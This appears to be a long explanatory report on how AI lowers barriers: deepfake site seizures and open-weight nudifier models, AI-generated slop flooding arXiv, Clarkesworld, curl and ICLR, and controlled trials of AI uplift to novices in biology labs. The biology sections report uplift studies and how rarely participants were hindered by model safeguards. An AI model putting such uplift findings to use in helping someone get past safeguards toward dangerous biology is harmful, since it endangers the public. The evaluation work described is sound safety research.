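Authorities can take down more images at once by seizing websites. The US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries* describes a federal warrant used to take down CFAKE.com, a site for fake nude pictures of famous women. Cole's (2026) *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* reports that New York prosecutors seized 12 more sites in September 2026, showing the likenesses of 1,200 people.

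The best evidence on whether closing a site reduces deepfake activity overall comes from 2025. The House passed the Act on 28 April, and MrDeepfakes shut down a week later after losing a service provider. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed three other websites until the end of September. They used activity in each site's ordinary pornography sections to forecast activity in its section for fakes had these events not happened. On one site, the section for fakes had 737 more posts a week than forecast, and the request board of the anonymous forum 4chan had 3,294 more. On the third site, posts labelled as AI-generated exceeded the forecast by 103 a week, while posts labelled as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly.

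Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret this mainly as displacement. The increase seems too large for that, because MrDeepfakes had accumulated only 48,734 posts in seven years, about 130 a week. AI tools were also improving throughout the period, which would increase fakes but not ordinary pornography, so the forecast was probably too low. On one site the rise had begun in March, before either event. The study is good evidence that passing a law and losing a major site did not stop the growth of fakes elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that they caused any of that growth. It also ends before the removal duty applied or anyone had gone to prison.

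Some legislators now want to ban the tools themselves. Minnesota has prohibited "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for such apps, argues on his blog Techdirt that the ban is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that the European Union is banning nudifier apps from December 2026, which is too recent for any results to be available.

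### Models that no company controls

X's block and Sora's consent policy rely on a company that can refuse requests, but people can use open-weight models without going through such a company. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from 4chan's request board between 27 January and 8 March 2026, while X's restrictions were in force. Using a commercial detector that estimates which model made an image or video, they attributed 43% of the images to the open-weight Stable Diffusion family and 67% of the videos to Wan.

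Some of the old barriers of equipment and skill remain there. The image model needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, which is common, but the video model needs 24, which many people do not have. Users also share thousands of modified models, which take some learning to run. Most visitors seem not to learn, and instead post a photograph and ask someone else to run the models on it. A small group makes much of the material, including one person who produced 780 items. These producers could refuse requests, as a printer or film laboratory once could, but they are there because they want to fulfil them. They also publish tutorials, so their skill is becoming less scarce.

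Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the items showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 5% in earlier research. The real change is probably smaller, because the earlier research focused heavily on MrDeepfakes, which allowed only fakes of celebrities. Private individuals still have good reason to worry about cheap tools, because few people would have made a fake of a classmate or colleague when it took days of skilled work.

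Controls at one company can still be worthwhile. Grok reached people who had no graphics card, no knowledge of 4chan and perhaps no prior intention of making such a picture, and it published the results where the target's friends could see them. Blocking those requests removes the easiest route for casual users, even if it doesn't stop the 4chan producers. Websites that host modified models can also delete those trained on a particular person, though copies are hard to remove from the internet for good. The Take It Down Act applies to anyone who publishes such a picture, whichever model made it, but the police must first identify that person, and 4chan users post anonymously.

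## Observation of systems that accept submissions

Magazines, grant agencies and software projects invite submissions from strangers. Few of those strangers mean any harm, but someone has to read what they send, so the number of submissions alone can overwhelm these systems, as Mowshowitz predicted might happen to the courts.

### How cheap text moves the cost to the reader

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short story takes 20 hours to write and an editor needs 10 minutes to reject it. In an hour, the editor can reject stories that took 120 hours to write, so one editor can serve many writers. If AI lets someone produce a passable story in two minutes, that person can create five hours of reading in an hour, enough to overwhelm the editor.

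The sender doesn't take the editor's time into account when deciding whether to submit a story. But the 20 hours of writing were part of the sender's own cost (C in the economic model), so they kept the number of stories down without the editor having to set a limit.

The text also has to be plausible, because an editor can reject gibberish at a glance. *Cheaper Production Makes Verification Expensive*, an article in the newsletter Capital Gains, argues that people trust a format partly because it used to be expensive to produce. A nonsensical research paper written by AI still arrives as a neatly formatted PDF. Readers therefore have to read further into each bad submission before they can reject it, and they also have more submissions to read.

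### A magazine and a bookshop

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, pays professional rates and considers stories from anyone. It normally received about 1,100 stories a month. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had rarely banned more than a few dozen people in a month, mostly for plagiarism. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he banned about 100 people in January 2023 and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February. The magazine received about 700 legitimate stories in those 20 days. On 20 February he closed it to submissions.

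Clarke reopened submissions in March with a filter he had built himself. It works like an email spam filter, but moves suspicious stories to the back of the queue instead of rejecting them. Clarke has not published the filter's error rates, but suppose it catches 95% of machine-written stories and wrongly flags 5% of the others. With February's numbers, it would move 475 machine-written stories and 35 legitimate ones to the back. The editor could read the remaining 690 in roughly the usual time, and the 35 legitimate stories would be read later. The magazine continued to accept stories from strangers, although machine-written ones kept arriving.

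In September 2023 Amazon limited authors who use its self-publishing service to three new titles a day, though they could ask for exceptions. It also required them to tell the company, but not readers, when AI had generated a book's text. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in new titles and wanted to prevent abuse. It released no counts from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot tell what the limit achieved.

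The limit of three titles a day is generous. It allows each account 1,095 titles a year, so three accounts could publish more in a year than the 3,001 titles Robertson gives for the whole of England in 1715. The limit can stop someone from uploading hundreds of books in an afternoon, and it might inconvenience a small publisher with a large back catalogue, but it doesn't stop a person from publishing one worthless book every day.

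### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is the largest preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is on topic and is real research, but they do not referee it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its new limit, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who were well above it. This is a latent structural constraint in Surden's sense, and arXiv noticed it when it disappeared.

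Submissions grew from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, or about 10% a year. They then grew by about 40% a year, to 40,363 in September 2026. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 24,700 that month. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

The extra papers are not all worthless, and AI may not explain all of them. The economics newsletter paulgp calculates that the number of machine learning papers grew by 18% a year both from 2022 to 2024 and from 2024 to 2026, which suggests that growth did not accelerate in the field where one would most expect it to. But Avasthi (2026), a critic of the new limit, reports that arXiv's category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in two years. Authors choose their papers' categories, so part of the difference may come from how they label similar work.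 The smaller engineering server engrXiv also grew, posting nearly 1,200 preprints in 2025, up from about 640, and its *wrap of 2025* (2025) attributes the rise to both greater visibility and AI-generated spam.

arXiv tried narrower controls first. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. From January 2026, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports, first-time submitters needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, where an email address from a reputable institution had been enough. In May arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist.

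Since 1 October, each person has been limited to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers, so good papers can wait days or weeks.

In October 2026, the first month under the limit, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. October is usually busier than September. In 2024, submissions rose from 20,569 in September to about 24,000 in October, or by about 7% after adjusting for the number of weekdays. Growth may therefore have slowed a little in 2026, but one month is too little data to tell.

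The total number of submissions is also a poor test of this control, because the limit applies to each submitter. If everyone obeyed it, the October papers came from at least 21,076 people, and the limit does not stop that number from growing. The law that allowed England only 20 master printers, by contrast, capped the whole trade. arXiv set the limit to share its moderators' time more fairly, so the best evidence that it works would be shorter delays for good papers or a smaller share of papers rejected by moderators. arXiv has not yet published data on either.

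The limit is easy to get round because it counts only the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, and Avasthi points out that paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale, can do the same. She thinks the limit will mostly affect honest people, such as a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters. Rejected papers also count, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of the author's quota for that month. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

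### Paying for bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data, and billions of devices use it. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, dates the project's reward scheme for people who report security flaws to April 2019. By the time it ended, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, according to the website CoClaw, or about $1,150 each.

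Stenberg estimates in his slides that 30–70% of submissions were slop (worthless AI-generated reports), though he says the exact rate is hard to assess. In mid-2025 the project received only about two reports a week, but each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, because a real flaw could have put a great many users at risk. A bad report could therefore waste up to 12 hours of volunteers' time, though its sender might have spent only a few minutes on it.

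Stenberg tried several less drastic remedies. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that he first required people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes a project document as saying that the bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. The economic model leads to the same conclusion. If an invented flaw has a one in a hundred chance of earning $1,150, the attempt is worth $11.50 on average, far more than a few minutes with a chatbot costs. Without the reward, B falls to whatever the sender gains in reputation.

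The effect of ending the bounty is hard to isolate because AI tools were getting better at finding real flaws at the same time. In April 2026 Stenberg said that the slop had given way to a flood of ordinary security reports, many of them good. Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who were only after money, but it did not reduce the team's workload for long, and it cannot explain why so many reports still arrived or why so many were correct.

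### Whom each control keeps out

The best figures on quotas come from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. ICLR (2026) reports that it received 19,525 valid submissions that year and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Under limits introduced for 2027, a person may be an author of at most 20 submissions, and only one of those may lack an author qualified to review for the conference.

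The limit of 20 affects very few people. ICLR says that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026, and that no author had more than 20 papers accepted. The limit for newcomers matters much more. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. Under the new rule, these people would have had to choose which of their roughly 1,600 papers to submit. Papers with no qualified reviewer were accepted at about half the usual rate, so the rule does target weaker work on average, but the organisers say many of these papers were excellent.

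Conferences also have to decide whose quota a paper counts against. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li et al., 2025) shows that once papers can have more than three authors, a conference cannot always enforce a per-author limit without hurting innocent co-authors. For example, a student's only paper may be rejected because a supervisor's name is on too many others. arXiv avoids this by counting a paper only against its submitter, but this also makes its limit easy to evade. ICLR's rule for newcomers has a different loophole, because a qualified researcher can agree to be listed as an author on a paper they did not work on. The organisers have asked people to report such arrangements.

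In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year. It also will not consider applications that AI has substantially written. The NIH acted after one researcher submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. No evaluation of the cap appears to be public. Even a clear fall in applications would be hard to attribute to the cap, because the agency's budget and staffing were in turmoil over the same period.

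Identity checks and endorsements keep out strangers, and quotas and bans depend on them, because a person could otherwise evade a quota or ban by opening a second account. These requirements burden newcomers, since a researcher at an obscure institution may not know anyone who can endorse them. There is no published count of honest authors who gave up for this reason. arXiv's rule on review articles and position papers raises a similar concern. According to a story on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper objected that young people, and people without much computing power, write a disproportionate share of such papers.

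Asking people to declare their use of AI excludes almost no one except those who answer honestly. MEXC's story cites an American Association for Cancer Research finding that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed using AI, although disclosure was mandatory. A ban on AI would also exclude good work. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes.

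Automated filters can keep a system open to newcomers, as Clarke's does, but they need constant upkeep. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, on the "short useful lifetime" of screening tools, because AI keeps changing and people adapt to arXiv's measures. arXiv avoids most false accusations by suspending authors only on "incontrovertible evidence," such as an invented reference or a note that the AI left in the text. That standard catches careless authors but misses anyone who checks the references before submitting. It can still hurt an honest co-author who did not check the whole paper, since arXiv normally holds all the authors responsible. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), experts on research integrity welcome the policy but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale.

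Clarke and Stenberg both considered fees and decided against them. Clarke thought a fee would exclude too many legitimate writers, and also refused to block the countries that most of the spam came from. Stenberg thought charging people to report a flaw would be hostile for an open project, even if they got the money back when the flaw was real.

A refundable deposit has an advantage over an ordinary fee or computational postage (making a sender's computer do some work for each email) because it costs careful senders less than careless ones. Suppose the deposit is $50 and is returned when a report is right. A careful researcher whose reports are right nine times in ten loses $5 per report on average, while a slop sender whose reports are right one time in a hundred loses $49.50. The deposit still keeps out anyone who does not have $50 to spare, and it gives the recipient a reason to reject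 good reports. It would also fail at a magazine like *Clarkesworld* if only accepted writers got refunds, because the magazine rejects nearly all human authors too.

Ending a reward deters only the people who wanted it, but they may include some skilled researchers who could afford to spend weeks looking for a flaw because a find might pay. Nobody has shown how many real flaws in curl went unreported after January 2026.

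These controls target congestion, where the damage grows with the number of items, and most of them would do little against someone who means harm. A quota of two papers a month would not stop someone with one dangerous paper to publish. A filter that let through 25 of 500 machine-written stories would have solved Clarke's problem, but a DNA supplier could not accept letting through 5% of dangerous orders. Unlike someone who means harm, most people who submit slop want a little money or a longer list of publications, so they resemble the casual group in the economic example, whom a small obstacle deters.

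### Whether checking is now the scarce resource

Some economists see these overloaded inboxes as part of a general change. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They conclude that people's capacity to verify, rather than intelligence, now limits economic growth.

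Lovén's *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (2026) applies a similar argument to research. He says the cost of producing plausible work that nobody can reproduce is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so publication becomes a weaker sign that a result is true. His *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) extends this to courts, professional licensing and other institutions that people rely on for judgment. Both papers are theoretical, and the inboxes are a rough test of them.

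arXiv and curl both fit the argument, since each ran short of people to check submissions and not of submissions. But reviewers were scarce before AI could write a paper. ICLR's organisers say that much of the growth in machine learning research came earlier, when newcomers were already outnumbering experts. Lovén also notes that submissions to the main conferences had grown several-fold over a decade, and that experiments had found reviewers' verdicts inconsistent long before language models were involved. AI has made an old shortage worse.

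Good work was also still scarce in most of these cases. Most of what Clarke received in February 2023 was easy to recognise as bad, but somebody had to open every file. He was short of time for sorting, which takes much less time per item than verification. Lovén's version of the argument allows for this better than Catalini and colleagues' does, because he says that a counterfeit of judgment has become easy to produce. The curl project's experience in 2026 is closer to a real abundance of good work. Its developers, and those who receive the flaws that AI companies now report in large numbers, have to repair what they confirm, so verification may not be the last bottleneck.

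The effort of checking also depends heavily on what is being checked. Lovén expects software to handle most checks on whether a paper's numbers agree, its citations exist and its code runs as described. Automation gives the checker a lasting advantage in these checks because the software compares the paper with something outside it. It gives no such advantage in judging whether an argument is interesting or well written, because the writer can use the same AI to sound convincing. Reviewers already use AI to save time. Lovén cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of reviews at recent AI conferences. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, since both may miss the same errors.

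Avasthi concludes that arXiv should process papers faster when they come with their raw data, code and a record of how the authors used AI. This would shift some of the work back to the sender. An honest researcher already has these materials and can attach them with little effort, while a paper mill would have to fake them convincingly for every paper. In Surden's terms, this is a better replacement for the lost barrier than a quota, because it burdens bad submitters much more than good ones.

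Asking authors to attach their data works only if somebody examines the data. Lovén cites a check of one journal issue in which 14 articles carried badges for sharing their data, and only one was fully reproducible. Software could do more of this checking than it does now, at least for papers whose results come from a computation. Clarke has no equivalent test because a short story has no data behind it, and a grant committee has none because it judges research that nobody has done yet.

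## Prices and controlled trials in laboratory biology

Making a virus from scratch takes DNA, equipment, knowledge and practical skill. Each of these requirements has kept some people from misusing biology, but they have not all become easier to meet at the same time. DNA became cheap long before anyone could ask a chatbot for help, while a laboratory still needs incubators and freezers. AI could plausibly make the knowledge easier to get and make up for a lack of practice, and researchers have tested this in controlled trials.

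### The price of DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies that charge by the base, a single letter of the genetic code. The price per base fell from roughly $10 around 2000 to less than $1 by about 2010 and about 10 cents by the late 2010s.

By 2017 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans had used purchased DNA to rebuild horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox. The work took about six months and reportedly cost about $100,000. The virus has about 212,000 bases, so the DNA alone would have cost about $2 million at year-2000 prices.

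The $100,000 was a marginal cost that left out the university laboratory and Evans's decades of research on related viruses. Advisers to the World Health Organization reported that the project had not required exceptional skill, but an experienced team's success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same money.

Language models did not cause this fall in price, and they do little to make equipment cheaper. Equipment may never have been a strong barrier, though. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, while biological work needs only common equipment that people with modest resources can get. They consider skill one of the main remaining barriers.

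### A trial with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how well the filters work.

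Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with materials safe enough for beginners. After a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid, they had three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and using cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. A fifth task was to measure RNA. Participants had a goal, a stocked laboratory and a list of materials that included useless ones, but no step-by-step instructions. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

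The main result comes from Hong and colleagues, and the rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

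Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group. The researchers had chosen this as their main measure in advance, and the difference was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four.

The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because someone who fails at one step usually cannot reach the next, so an early lead carries over into later steps. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where AI users succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Their higher success rate on that task narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059),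 though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

### What nine successes can rule out

Nine completions are too few to measure a small effect. If two more AI users had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8%. Going by the completion rates alone, AI could have cut a beginner's chance of finishing to a quarter of what it was without AI, or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

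After the completion rates turned out too low to be informative, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.6. This later analysis deserves less trust than the measure they chose in advance, but both make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave the average beginner a fivefold advantage. Both are consistent with a modest benefit or none.

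In the economic model, the trial measured p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It provided little information about C, the costs that might stop someone from starting, because participants faced almost none of them. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and paid people by the hour. Hong and colleagues did find that more participants with AI than without it began each task. If AI makes people more willing to begin, attempts could rise even with little change in the success rate.

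An average may also be the wrong measure when a single success could be catastrophic. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus task, so anyone who succeeded at both the DNA and virus tasks had finished all the core tasks. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual rates were two to three times as high, which suggests that success was concentrated in a few capable people. The AI group had only 77 people, so the trial can't measure how much AI would help the most capable beginner in a thousand.

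A real project would be harder in some ways than the trial, which left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the DNA task, and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous process. But a determined person could spend much longer than the trial's eight weeks of half-days. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

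### What forecasters had expected

The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks.

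Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with median predicted success rates of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. However, the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected the rate to double. In Hong and colleagues' statistical model, the estimated gain on the core tasks is about a third, though with wide uncertainty. The virologists may therefore have been roughly right about AI's effect even though they badly underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner.

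Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though nearly half did not change their answer. The median rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of AI users succeeded, against 5% of the others. The forecasters expected this fivefold advantage to roughly double the risk, so they evidently think beginners' laboratory skill matters but is one obstacle among several. These forecasts are opinions about a very rare event, and a year without such an outbreak would not show which of them was right.

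The forecasters also predicted that 7% of AI users would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had just learned that they had been too optimistic about AI, so they may have overcorrected.

### A test on computers

AI appeared to help far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments questions and computing problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and over 17% for people who could use AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure, 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of scores.

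On a test of practical virology problems, beginners with AI scored 28%, beginners without it 5%, and experts without it 22%. AI-assisted beginners beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher working alone than beginners did using them.

AI made no clear difference on one set, a long virology design problem, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of AI's value to a beginner is in finding and selecting the right information. But they accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the comparison is weaker than the others.

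The study also bears on whether AI companies' refusals can replace the cost of expertise as a barrier. Of the participants who used AI, 89.6% gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on refusals, but some participants may have had trouble without showing it, and companies have changed their safeguards since 2025. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter protections than its earlier models.

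### A smaller laboratory study

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task, which took about three days, was to put a gene into harmless bacteria so that they produced proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five people used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

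On the first attempt, one person in the internet group finished all three days' work, compared with three in the AI group. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the AI group, and tests detected the product in two and three of the samples, respectively. A difference of one person could easily be chance. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, which probably helped both groups and made any effect of AI harder to see.

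The observers' accounts are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that people lost time reading them. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that AI companies could exploit this weakness by having models refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory machines. This would also hinder honest students, and anyone who found a manual or video could get around it.

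### Tacit knowledge and wrong answers

The leading explanation for the gap between results on screen and in the laboratory is tacit knowledge. Someone can read that a sample must be kept sterile, but doing so reliably takes practice, and recognising healthy cells under a microscope takes experience. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn such skills better from demonstrations than from text.

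The results for individual tasks do not fit this explanation very well. Growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet 55% of the internet group managed it, far more than the researchers had anticipated. This was also the task where AI helped most. AI users had no advantage in assembling DNA, even though it begins with choosing the right pieces from a list, which a computer should do well.

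In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' chat logs and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. They found that only 29 people had ended up with both the right DNA pieces and a method that could work. The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as having requested the correct pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Because only 12 of the 56 completed the task, the original count had made poor manual technique look like the problem.

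Of those 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, so incorrect information explains some of the failures that looked like a lack of practice. Practice still mattered, since the other 17 failed despite having a workable plan. The 29 were probably also more capable than the rest, in which case 41% overestimates how many of the whole group would succeed with such a plan.

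Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may also not know how to use a model well. They may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often did better alone. But people who used AI more heavily did not grow cells more successfully, so simply encouraging beginners to ask more questions might not help.

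A final part of the explanation is that a benchmark question tests one step, while a laboratory project fails if any step fails. If AI raises the chance of getting each step right from 70% to 80% in a hypothetical ten-step project, the chance of finishing rises from about 3% to 11%. That is almost a fourfold improvement, but a trial of modest size could easily miss it because about nine people in ten still fail.

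### How long practice takes to acquire

Even if tacit knowledge explains most of the gap, it may be a weak barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak, who also write for SecureBio, object to treating tacit knowledge as one thing. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for safety.

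The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks without a teacher. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though someone else had equipped the laboratory, so learning basic skills does not quickly lead to a finished project. Both findings suggest that the barrier is mostly time, which discourages a casual person far more than someone prepared to spend a year on the work.

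### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. METR says the first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR recommends running a trial about every six months, with quick benchmark tests of each model released in between.

The best indirect evidence comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly worded questions. They say this suggests that a trial with newer models could find a larger effect. Their figures allow a rough estimate for the DNA task. If all 60 AI users who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people (32% of the group) would have finished instead of 12. The increase in people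 completing the whole sequence would have been smaller, because only 18% of the group produced the virus.

Most other recent tests have been run on computers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Neither test involves beginners doing physical laboratory work, so neither can show how many people would now finish Active Site's tasks.

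The newest models are uneven at laboratory judgment, even in tests done entirely on a computer. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of biology laboratories, asking them to choose the next experiment. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, but the two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. One-sentence hints showed that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed. A user who can supply such a hint will therefore get more out of the same model than a beginner who can't.

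### Robots in place of hands

Robots that handle cells and liquids could remove the need for manual skill. Riddle (2026), in *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, describes a laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks where AI-controlled robots have replaced the benches. Co-founder Reshma Shetty recalls being surprised when she first saw a notebook entry written by a model. The scientists say they want to hand over their most laborious work.

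AI can already do much of the programming that such laboratories need. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory's robots and instruments. The researchers still designed the experiments, did the bench work and judged whether each criterion had been met. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites results in which AI agents outperformed the median expert on DNA design and laboratory automation tasks. Writing correct instructions for a robot is a knowledge problem, so one would expect AI to improve fastest here.

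Some companies already run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet and never visit. Paying a fee may be far easier for these customers than practicing the techniques themselves. But the company knows who is paying, sees what materials arrive, and can refuse the work, whereas a person who learns the same techniques at home needs nobody's approval.

The owner of a laboratory that runs experiments for customers can act as a gatekeeper only by checking the work. A technician who handles a sample may notice something odd about it even if no one planned a check. A fully automated laboratory would lose that accidental safeguard, and its owner would have to design a control to replace it. Someone who bought the robots would avoid the gatekeeper too, but would have to pay for the equipment. No published trial appears to have compared beginners who use an automated laboratory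 with beginners who do the work by hand.

### Whether beginners are the right people to test

Critics of these trials argue that AI's help to trained people matters more than its help to novices. A trained person starts much closer to success, can ask precise questions and is more likely to spot a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with even basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do. The Active Site trial found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped participants grow cells, but they were all near-beginners, so it was a poor test of the idea.

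An example, again with invented numbers, shows the source of the disagreement. Suppose that 10 trained people and 90 beginners each try to make something dangerous, and that each trained person has a 10% chance of success and each beginner has a 0.1% chance.

| | Successes by trained people | Successes by beginners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| AI doubles trained people's chances | 2 | 0.09 | 2.09 |
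| AI raises beginners' chances tenfold | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| AI also brings in ten times as many beginners | 1 | 9 | 10 |

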